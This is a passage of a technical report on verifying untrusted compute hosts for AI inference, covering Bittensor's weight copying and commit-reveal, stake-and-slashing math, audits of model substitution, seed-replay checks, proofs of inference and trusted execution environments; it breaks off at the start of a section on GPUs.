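Bittensor pays hosts, called *miners*, for what they produce, and other participants, called *validators*, score the quality of that work. The network is divided into markets, called subnets, for tasks such as generating text or predicting protein structures. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners receive 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens, validators receive 41 percent, and the subnet's owner receives 18 percent.

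Validators lock up tokens as a *stake*, and the network weights each validator's scores in proportion to its stake. Other token holders can add to a validator's stake in return for a share of its earnings. An algorithm called Yuma Consensus then combines the scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with more than half of the stake met or exceeded, and lowers any higher scores to that level.

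Suppose four validators hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60 percent of the stake gave at least 0.3, so the consensus is 0.3, and the 0.9 is counted as 0.3. The last validator may be a friend of the miner, or the miner under another name, but it can't raise the score above 0.3 with only a tenth of the stake. Validators that together hold more than half the stake can set any score they like.

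The algorithm has no correct answers to compare the scores against, so it can only reward validators for agreeing with each other. Each validator builds up a claim on the earnings of the miners it scores well, but any part of a score above the consensus adds nothing to that claim. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developers, shows that in a single round, a validator does best by reporting exactly the consensus.

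### Validators who copied instead of checking

Evaluating miners costs money, and every validator's scores (Bittensor calls them weights) used to be public as soon as they were submitted, so some validators stopped evaluating and copied other validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a documentation page last updated in August 2026, says that many large copiers calculated the consensus from the published scores and submitted that. They earned more per token of stake than any single honest validator. An honest validator earns less because its measurements always differ a little from everyone else's, and copiers avoided both this loss and the cost of evaluation. The working paper estimates that the rewards at stake are in the order of millions of dollars a month.

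When validators copy scores instead of checking miners' work, they also harm people who never deal with a validator. If most validators copy, a few honest ones do all the checking, and a miner that has started to deliver bad work can keep its old score for longer.

The developers responded with *commit-reveal*, in which each validator publishes a commitment to its scores and reveals the scores only after a delay. The commitment is a hash of the scores and a random number. Without the random number, a validator that submitted the same scores twice would publish the same hash twice, and a copier could recognise the scores. The current version encrypts the scores so that they are decrypted automatically when the delay ends. Until then, a copier has only old scores to copy. If the miners' performance has changed since, those scores will differ from the consensus and the copier will earn less.

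To measure how much a delay would reduce a copier's earnings, the developers replayed about two days of real data from May 2024 on 30 subnets. They added an imaginary validator with 5 percent of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's earnings per token below those of the median validator. The necessary delay ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. On the other ten, no delay they tried was enough. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a shorter account by three of the developers, Liu, Yu and Steeves, gives the reduction in the copier's relative earnings as between 0 and 11 percent, depending on the subnet.

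That is a small penalty. A copier could instead stop validating and lend its stake to an honest validator, which by default keeps 18 percent of the earnings. Copying is therefore the better choice unless it reduces earnings by more than 18 percent, which it did not do on any of the 30 subnets, so the working paper expects copiers to remain. The comparison also leaves out the money a copier saves by not evaluating miners, so a copier that earns 5 percent less than an honest validator may still make a larger profit. Longer delays also hurt new miners, which wait longer for their scores to count and may lose their place on the subnet before then.

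A companion paper, *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), tests an addition called liquid alpha, which gives validators more credit for recognising an undervalued miner early. In a small simulation where one miner suddenly became much better, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of the dividends by about a quarter at the fifth round. When the miner improved only slightly, it reduced the share by 6 percent, and from the eighth round on it helped the copier. On real data, liquid alpha shortened the necessary delay on eight subnets, but on others neither the delay nor liquid alpha made copying unattractive.

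Both measures depend on miners' scores changing over time. The formal argument for commit-reveal assumes that conditions flip at random every round, which makes the previous round's scores worthless half the time. The 2026 documentation acknowledges that if the ranking of miners is too static, "nothing can prevent weight copying". It advises subnet owners to design tasks that demand continuous improvement.

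This advice is awkward for the accounting company, which wants hosts to keep running the agreed agent unaltered. Hosts that all did so would deserve the same score every time, so a validator could copy that score without checking their work. The copied score would be correct until a host began to cheat, and the company needs validators to detect that.

The working paper proposes two ways to check the validators themselves. Where nobody knows the true quality of an answer, the network could pay validators by *peer prediction*. In one version, it pays two validators for agreeing about the same piece of work, minus an amount based on how often they agree about unrelated pieces. Validators who give everything top marks would agree just as often in both cases and earn nothing. The network could also slip in occasional tests with known answers and fine validators that fail, an idea the paper leaves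 for future work.

### What the rewards followed

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined who received the tokens, using 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets (token accounts) on all 64 subnets that were active between March 2023 and February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated how strongly stake, performance and reward were correlated (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none).

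| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward | Stake and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0 |

The high figure for validators is expected, because the rules pay them in proportion to stake. The miners' figures are more troubling, because miners with larger stakes earned more without performing better, and good performance raised earnings only slightly.

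However, "performance" here comes from the network's own scores. A validator's performance is its agreement with the other validators, which a copier can achieve without evaluating anything. One of Lui and Sun's proposed remedies for copying is to pay validators more for agreement, but copiers would collect the extra pay unless the scores were well hidden.

The study's data on concentration don't depend on the scores. On a typical subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake, which is enough to dictate the consensus. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people who would have to cooperate may be even smaller. The study did not look for cases of a majority abusing this power. Its data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets,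 so the figures may no longer hold.

Participants can also exploit the rules of a subnet without faking anything. Subnet 9, where miners trained language models, used to give the whole reward to the best model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company behind the subnet, reports that this encouraged miners to hoard models, though it doesn't say how many did. The new design splits one large model among the miners and pays a fixed amount per unit of training. Validators pick miners at random, without telling them, and rerun part of their work.

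Rerunning the work is a far better check than comparing opinions, but it works only if every miner follows the prescribed calculation. Quinque and colleagues accept that this prevents miners from improving the training method. Work is harder to check this way on a subnet that follows Bittensor's advice to reward constant innovation.

### Stakes and fines

Many networks ask hosts for a deposit, also called a stake, and confiscate some or all of it if a check catches them cheating. This is called *slashing*. The size of the deposit needed depends on how often the network catches cheats.

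Suppose that a host gains *g* if it cheats undetected, and loses its stake *S* if the network catches it, which happens with probability *p*. On average the host gains (1 − *p*)*g* and loses *pS*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

If the network catches one cheat in 20, the stake has to exceed 19 times the gain.

| Chance of being caught | Stake needed against a gain of $1 | Stake needed against a gain of $100,000 |
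|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | $9.9 million |
| 5% | $19 | $1.9 million |
| 10% | $9 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $1 | $100,000 |

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) builds a complete protocol on this principle. A randomly chosen host does the job. With probability *p*, the protocol then picks one or more other hosts to repeat it, and if the results differ, an arbitration process decides whom to fine. The first host doesn't know whether another host will check its work, or which one. But if it belongs to a group that controls a share *r* of the network, the checker may be an accomplice.

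For AI jobs with a single checker, Zhang and Wang find that everyone's best strategy is to be honest if

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)),

where *C* is the cost of running the model and *R* is the payment for the job. Say a job costs the host 1 cent and pays 1.2 cents, the stake is $1 and a tenth of the network colludes. The network then needs to check only about 1.1 percent of jobs. Even if half of the network colludes, 2 percent is enough.

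These numbers are low because Zhang and Wang's formula assumes that the profit from undetected cheating equals the payment for the job. That assumption fits a host that skips the calculation and keeps the fee, but not one that alters the accounting software to reach the people who install it.

The protocol also requires honest hosts to produce identical results, so Zhang and Wang prescribe special arithmetic that removes the rounding differences between machines. Boniardi and colleagues consider exact comparison unworkable on ordinary GPUs. In a dispute, the two hosts broadcast the customer's input to the whole network so that the other participants can vote, which means a customer with private files would have to make them public to get a cheating host fined.

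Checkers also need a reason to check. Zhang and Wang cite an earlier analysis which found that in most existing decentralised systems, a validator does best by cheating some of the time. If everyone is honest, checking costs money and finds nothing, so people stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. Zhang and Wang's own protocol avoids this by ordering checks at random and paying for them whether or not they find anything.

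Gonka, a working network, checks between 1 and 10 percent of tasks, and fewer for hosts with a good reputation. If it catches a host cheating, the host loses its rewards for the whole epoch and Gonka refunds the customer. The network can also slash the host's deposit for invalid results, at most once per epoch. But a fifth of a host's weight needs no deposit, so a host can take part with nothing to lose except its rewards. A host can withdraw its deposit after only one more epoch, which leaves little time to discover a well-hidden fault. The network destroys the coins it confiscates, so none of them go to the customer who suffered the damage.

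### Hosts that a fine cannot deter

Fines work best against hosts that cut costs, because a modest deposit outweighs the little that a skipped job saves.

The network cannot find out how large *g* is for a host that wants to harm a particular customer. The host may also keep its gain after the network catches it. Gonka checks results after delivering them, and by then a flawed code change may already be in use. If the host does keep its gain, the condition becomes *pS* > *g*, which raises the stake in the $100,000 example from $1.9 million to $2 million. Few honest hosts could afford either amount. A Mac earns $1.23 a day on the Darkbloom network, so its owner would need more than 4,000 years to earn the stake. Honest hosts would also risk losing their stake to a mistaken check.

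An intruder who breaks into an honest host's machine puts someone else's deposit at risk. A firm under a court order may comply even if it loses its deposit, because the penalty for disobeying the court is worse. Fines can lead careless hosts to maintain their machines better, but they can't prevent faults that the owner doesn't know about.

Checking results cannot expose a host that only reads the customer's files or copies the model. For such a host, the probability *p* is zero, so *pS* is zero no matter how large the stake is.

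## Can the customer check which model produced an answer?

Confiscating a host's deposit only works if someone can tell a wrong answer from a right one. This is hard with language models because two honest hosts running the same model can produce different text, and a cheaper model's answers usually look plausible.

A host can save money by serving a smaller model than the one it sold, or by serving the right model with *quantization*, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 32 billion weights fills 64 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer GPUs. Customers can't detect quantization from the price, since *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that prices for a single open model differ by up to thirtyfold between hosts.

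Compression can noticeably reduce quality. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer the open model gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran an 8-bit version averaged 5.5 points lower on one set of maths problems, and 9 points lower on a harder set, than the 13 that ran it at 16 bits. The hosts labelled the compressed versions, but sometimes only as "Turbo" or "Fast", which few customers would take as a warning.

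### What audits have found

The worst published results come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. The paper identifies 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tests eight models at each of three services. A fingerprinting program put a fixed set of questions to each of the 24 endpoints (one model at one service) and matched the answers against a database of known models. For 11 endpoints, the best match was a different model from the one on sale. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

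Zhang and colleagues measured the program's error rates on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest endpoints and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At the 3 percent rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be a false alarm. But in four of them the best match was a more expensive model from the same maker, and substituting that model would not save the host money.

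A matching fingerprint can also be misleading. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, although one matched only loosely. Yet they answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause.

Another audit of resellers, *KBF* (2026), lists results for 28 endpoints on six platforms. It flagged seven, six of which were labeled as Claude models. A flag means the endpoint's answers differed statistically from the real model's, which could have causes other than substitution.

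Open models are easier to audit because the auditor can download the weights and run the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this to look for hosts that send only some requests to a substitute. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which make all their replies somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor therefore first adjusts the assumed *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, until the batch as a whole looks typical. The auditor then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the host if there are more of these than honest settings produce.

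The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints whose documentation and behaviour gave no reason for suspicion. The chance of a false alarm was at most 6.9 percent for each. To measure detection, the researchers replaced some of the advertised model's replies with another model's. The table shows how often 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, exposed a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary settings.

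| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another maker | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model on two services, so detection depends a lot on how a service is configured. A substitute that closely resembles the original may go undetected, but it also saves the host less, at least when the two models are the same size.

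Hosts can also change the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) tests for this by comparing the number of tokens a service reports charging for with the number the submitted message should contain. Of 75 endpoints for open models, nine reported a constant surplus, which the researchers attribute to hidden prompts. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, and at five of the nine endpoints it was a single token. The test relies on the host's own count, so a host can conceal an added instruction by reporting the expected number.

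An audit describes a service only at the time of the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. When the researchers asked hosts about some of these changes, two said they could not share details. Repeated testing need not cost much. *Forty Questions* sent 36,918 requests to 104 endpoints for $7.20, and the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

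These tests mostly assume that the host doesn't adapt to them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest host might recognise test questions and answer only those properly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges that its method is untested against a host that knows how the method works. The tests also measure a service across many replies, so the accounting company from the earlier example could learn that its host usually runs the right model, but not whether that model wrote yesterday's code change.

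### Why an honest host can fail an exact comparison

To check a single reply, the company could run the same prompt on a trusted machine and compare the two texts. This often fails even if the host is honest. A language model writes one token at a time, and when two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference of the kind that affects volunteers' computers can change which one is chosen. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply may then differ too.

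A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when the randomness is removed from its choices. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the token it rated highest, and produced 80 different replies. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can slightly change the result, and that order depends partly on how many other customers' requests the GPU is handling at that moment. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the other requests can also affect which weights are chosen. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites further tests in which the type and number of GPUs changed the output.

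Engineers can remove much of this variation by using special software on fixed hardware, and an exact comparison then works. But a customer who rents from several hosts will usually get different GPUs and software.

Configuration mistakes can look like cheating too. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes tests for companies that host them. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in the test without a formatting error. The engineer was using the right model and trying to run it properly, but calls the first attempt "broken". Agents act through tool calls, so this kind of fault can severely impair them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that tool errors compound in agents, and that long maths answers reveal faults that short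 tests miss.

### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates rounding differences but leaves a host little room to cheat. It relies on how each token is chosen. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Common serving software then adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator, so anyone who knows the generator's starting number, the *seed*, can reproduce the noise.

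The verifier runs the prompt and the host's finished reply through its own trusted copy of the model. It can process all the tokens in parallel because they already exist, which gives it three to five times the throughput of generating the reply. At each position, it regenerates the noise and works out which token it would have chosen after the host's text up to that point, so an early disagreement doesn't invalidate later comparisons.

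If the verifier would have chosen token *v* and the host reported token *h*, the score for that position is

(*ℓ_v* + *T g_v*) − (*ℓ_h* + *T g_h*),

where *ℓ* is the model's own score for a token, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. The result is zero if both chose the same token. Suppose the verifier's token totals 12.31. If the host's token totals 12.29, the gap is 0.02, and rounding could easily explain it. If it totals 8.31, the gap is 4, which is rare in honest runs. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

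In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched between an honest host and the verifier. A slightly wrong configuration often matches at over 95 percent of positions too, so the verifier needs many tokens to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, and the table gives results for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using honest comparison runs from several hardware set-ups. The scores measure how well the check separates honest from faulty batches while raising false alarms at most 1 percent of the time. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

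| What the host did wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed only the stored context to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The check can detect heavy compression from a few pages of text, but it missed the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same kind of GPU and software as the host, the check detected that change within a few thousand tokens.

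Sharing the seed also makes the check harder to evade. A simpler test measures only how likely the reply is under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until its average likelihood matched, but the seed-based check still detected the compression.

Replay is affordable if the customer checks only a sample of replies. If a replay costs a fifth to a third as much as generating the reply, checking 5 percent of replies adds 1 to 1.7 percent to the bill. The customer needs the weights and a trusted machine that can run the model, and the host has to accept a seed and disclose how it uses the seed.

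An auditor can do without the host's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each and compared the scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit version and SiliconFlow's to the 8-bit version, as each had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with an older built-in prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. Karvonen and colleagues do not accuse any of the five of cheating. A host could cheat, though, by serving the right model whenever a customer sets the temperature to zero and a cheaper one otherwise.

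The check is best at finding persistent faults because it scores a batch of several thousand tokens as a whole, not each reply in it. If a host forged one short command in a long session, the gaps at those few tokens might be large, but the average would barely change. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare large gaps helps detect faults that affect 1 percent of tokens, but they did not test a host that alters a single command.

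### Commitments to the model's internal values

As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers at every layer, and these internal values reveal much more than the words it chooses. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a variant of their method in which the host sends a compressed summary of these values, and it detected 4-bit compression with two tokens. But they point out that a host could pass any check that compares only internal values by writing the reply itself, running the real model over it and reporting the genuine values. The model would never have chosen those words, which for an agent might be a command.

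*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this type of check to networks without a trusted verifier. The host that writes a reply publishes a commitment to the internal values it computed. The protocol then uses verifiable random numbers to choose several other hosts, which run the model over the finished text. Like Bittensor's validators, these checkers commit to their own values before anyone reveals theirs. The protocol then picks random positions in the text, the participants reveal their values there, and a program on a blockchain compares them, allowing for rounding differences. A participant whose values fall outside that tolerance loses money.

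The same machines write replies and check them, and the messages for both jobs look alike, so a host can't easily tell which it is doing. If dishonest hosts dominate the group checking a reply, a participant can appeal once to a newly drawn group. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough as long as most checkers in the whole network are honest. As in volunteer computing, one party with many accounts could break that assumption.

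Wang and colleagues estimate that checking a reply takes about 1 percent of the computation needed to write it. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, so it gives 1 percent only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt, but agents usually read far more than they write. The speed-up that Karvonen and colleagues report for this kind of pass suggests that each checker needs 20 to 33 percent of the computation used to write the reply. Every checker also reads the whole text, including any of the accounting company's files in it.

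*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation and lets the customer check the host's work without a GPU. The host arranges the model's internal values in multidimensional tables and commits to them. The customer then chooses some layers and positions, favoring the layers that most affect the output, and the host reveals the values there with a short proof that they match the commitment. For Llama 2, this added 0.97 percent to the host's running time, and the customer's check took 0.12 percent as long as the host's run.

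The scheme has low overhead but gives a weaker guarantee. The cryptography makes it practically impossible for the host to change a value after committing to it, but Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks don't establish where the value came from. The customer has only a chance of catching a wrong reply, and that chance depends on which positions they challenge. A trusted party must also generate the scheme's public parameters and erase the secret used to create them.

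### Proving that the reply follows from the weights

A cryptographic proof can cover the whole calculation, and the customer can check it without the weights or a GPU. The host first commits to the weights. With each reply, it then supplies a proof that running the committed model on the prompt gives exactly that reply.

To build the proof, the host records every intermediate number in the calculation and commits to this record. A set of equations specifies how each number must follow from earlier ones. Checking every equation directly would take about as long as running the model, so the proof system combines the equations into polynomials and tests these at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim about a low-degree polynomial has almost no chance of passing if the test draws its point from about 2^124 possibilities.

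A *zero-knowledge* proof also hides the record and the weights from whoever checks it. zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, could handle models with up to 13 billion weights. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proof for a single new token from a model of that size took up to 15 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, plus another 23 days for the commitments. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A system can avoid most of that work by proving a single pass over the finished text, similar to the pass a replay runs.

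*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published in November, takes this approach. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. The shorter proof costs about 6.4 cents. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. If the accounting company's agent took 50 steps of 4,096 tokens each, the proofs would take about 77 minutes of GPU time and cost $3.20.

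Sable's proof fails unless the reply is exactly what the calculation gives, and the chance that a false proof passes is around 2^−103. Solberg made this possible by replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. The customer therefore gets a proof about a slightly different model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. The effect was smaller on tests of general knowledge and school maths, where whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

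The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's weights. This isn't a problem if the accounting company uses an open model.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one data-centre GPU, but it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, and its top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text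 and 9.4 percent in another.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), also from November, is by an independent researcher and is not a successor from Anthropic. Song objects to whole-number versions of models because companies don't actually run them. An honest host's reply can differ from the whole-number model's, which leaves the host with no valid proof. In Song's design, the host runs its model as usual and commits to a record of the calculation. It then proves that a random sample of the steps was correct within the limits of normal rounding.

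Sampling weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a host can skip almost half of the calculation, or substitute almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. If it exceeds half, each sampled step has at least an even chance of exposing it, so it passes 105 samples with a probability of at most 2^−105. Even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of success is about one in two trillion. Song's default is three such sets, or 315 samples. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples, and the proof then requires 6.6 times as much work.

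Song chose these limits to catch hosts that cut costs. A host that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong, so a tolerance of one half is enough to catch it. A host that mixes two models within a reply has to keep both in memory and saves less than half. These limits don't protect the accounting company from a host that wants to plant a flaw, because a harmful command may be only a dozen tokens in a reply of thousands. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output by a host that has done the full calculation.

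It is also far from handling large models in full. A hidden-weight proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of the one in Sable's main test, took 450 seconds with 153 samples. Checking that proof takes an ordinary processor about 10 milliseconds. Song ran a proof for a 30-billion-weight model in 1.49 seconds, but it covered only a narrow part of the system and used public weights.

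### When the weights are secret

The accounting company knows which weights its host should use, and anyone can calculate the commitment for an open model's weights. A customer of a closed model can't do this because only the seller has seen the weights. The proof shows only that the reply follows from the weights the seller committed to.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows why this matters for customers who pay by model size. A seller can announce a large architecture but commit to weights that make it do no more than a much smaller model would. The seller can then run the small model, pay only for that, and still produce valid proofs for the large one. The customer can't detect this from the proofs, because they correctly show that the replies follow from the committed weights.

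Gong and colleagues say they have not broken the cryptography. The proofs were never designed to guarantee how much computation a seller does, although the paper quotes two cryptocurrency companies whose explanations suggest that a proof confirms a model's size. The result doesn't apply when the weights are public or when the customer can compare the commitment with a known model. Gong and colleagues add that testing a service's behaviour might expose a seller who exaggerates a lot. Customers who care only about the quality of the answers can measure it directly, and are little worse off if a small model produces good ones.

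Jin and colleagues propose another way to check secret weights. The host records hashes of the internal values at the boundaries between blocks of layers. When the customer asks for an audit, a trusted execution environment on the host's side recomputes a few randomly chosen blocks and reports whether the results match the recorded hashes. The weights stay with the host, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

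### What a passed check leaves open

If the accounting company checks every reply and all of them pass, it knows, within the method's tolerance, that the agreed model wrote those replies to the inputs on record. If it uses its own copy of the prompt for the check, it will also detect any instructions the host added.

But the recorded inputs may be false, because an agent on the host's machine sees only what the host passes on. If the host alters a bug report before the agent sees it, the agreed model will run correctly on the altered version and the check will pass. Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things FlashProve-Next does not cover.

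The host can also influence a reply by choosing the random numbers. A host that picks the seed can run the model many times and submit the reply it likes best, with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the customer supplies.

Like any check of results, these methods can't reveal whether the host copied the company's files, login or model. Even a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights only from the people who check it, because the host has to hold the weights and the customer's data to produce the proof.

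Finally, the check can confirm that the model wrote a tool call, but not that the host carried it out. If the model writes an instruction to run the accounting software's tests, the host can skip them and report that they passed. The agent will then use that false report as input to its next verified reply.

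## What does a trusted execution environment promise?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop a host from reading the customer's files or faking a tool's output, which checking the host's results cannot do. This processor feature isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter it. The hardware also signs a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the software loaded into the TEE. The customer can check this statement before handing over any secrets.

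### How the processor isolates an agent

Cloud servers usually run customers' software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, each with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the real machine's memory among them. The host controls the hypervisor, which on an ordinary server can read everything in every virtual machine.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent the host from reading the data in a protected virtual machine's memory. Intel has built TDX into its server processors since the fifth generation of Xeon, and AMD has offered SEV-SNP since the "Milan" generation of EPYC (Lee, António and Khan, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*). The processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the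 data only inside the chip, so a host that reads the memory gets ciphertext. The hardware is also designed to detect memory contents that the host has altered or replaced with older ones.

The protection ends when data leaves the virtual machine. The disk and the network connection still belong to the host, so software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt whatever it stores or sends.

If the accounting company runs its maintenance agent this way, the model, the prompt, the private files and the repository login sit in encrypted memory. The agent runs its tests there too, so the host can't report a pass for a test that never ran. Bug reports arrive over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the host can't rewrite them on the way.

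But the host starts the virtual machine. The host could start one that contains spyware or has the protection switched off, and claim to have done as asked. The company therefore needs evidence before it sends anything secret.

### How the hardware identifies the software

As a protected virtual machine starts, the system computes a hash of each important piece of software, including the firmware that starts the machine and the kernel, the core of the operating system. These hashes make up the *measurement*. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains how TDX stores it. One register holds the hash of the initial firmware and cannot change after launch. Four others accept new entries but nobody can reset them. Each entry changes the register's value to

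new value = hash(old value, new entry),

so the final value depends on every entry and on their order. If the host swaps the kernel, the final value changes, and the host can't feasibly find a further entry that would restore the expected one.

The virtual machine then requests a *quote*, a signed statement of the register values. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the chain of trust behind the signature on Intel machines. An attestation key on the machine signs the quote. A key specific to that machine certifies the attestation key, and Intel's provisioning service certifies the machine's key. Anyone can follow these certificates back to Intel. AMD's procedure is similar, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

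The host doesn't hold the key that signs the measurement, so it can't forge one, as it could on an ordinary machine.

The host could replay a genuine quote that it recorded earlier. To prevent this, the company sends a fresh random number, which the virtual machine includes in a field of the quote reserved for the machine's own data. The virtual machine can also use this field to bind its public encryption key to the quote. Without that binding, the host could present a genuine quote with its own key, and could then read any secrets the company encrypted with that key.

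### When the customer releases its secrets

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe this procedure on Targon, a permissionless network whose hosts are anonymous and paid. Four of the six researchers work for Manifold Labs, which runs the network, and two for Intel. They explain the design but do not report any attempts to break it. A new machine joins in five steps:

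1. Targon prepares a disk image and encrypts it with a new random key. It calculates the measurement that an unmodified start should produce, and stores this value and the key on a key server.
2. The host downloads the encrypted image and starts it.
3. A small program that runs before the rest of the operating system obtains a quote and sends it to the key server.
4. The key server asks Intel's verification service to check the quote, then compares the measurement with the expected one.
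5. If they match, the key server releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. If they don't, the disk stays encrypted.

The accounting company could protect its own secrets the same way. It would encrypt the weights and files before sending them, and release the decryption key and the repository login only to a virtual machine with the expected measurement. Whoever sets that measurement decides which software can receive the secrets, and therefore who can later change the agent.

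On Targon, Manifold Labs prepares the image, sets the expected measurement and manages the jobs that run inside. Patidar and colleagues list a way for customers to verify the machines themselves as future work. Until that exists, customers have to trust Manifold Labs as well as Intel and Nvidia, though they no longer have to trust an anonymous host.

The network repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, each time with a new random number. If a machine fails attestation, Targon stops giving it work and moves its jobs elsewhere. The key server also records the network address a virtual machine first attested from and rejects requests from any other address. This makes it harder for a host to copy the disk and start it on another machine. But if the host's address changes for an innocent reason, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible, and an agent that saved its work only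 on that disk would lose that work.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

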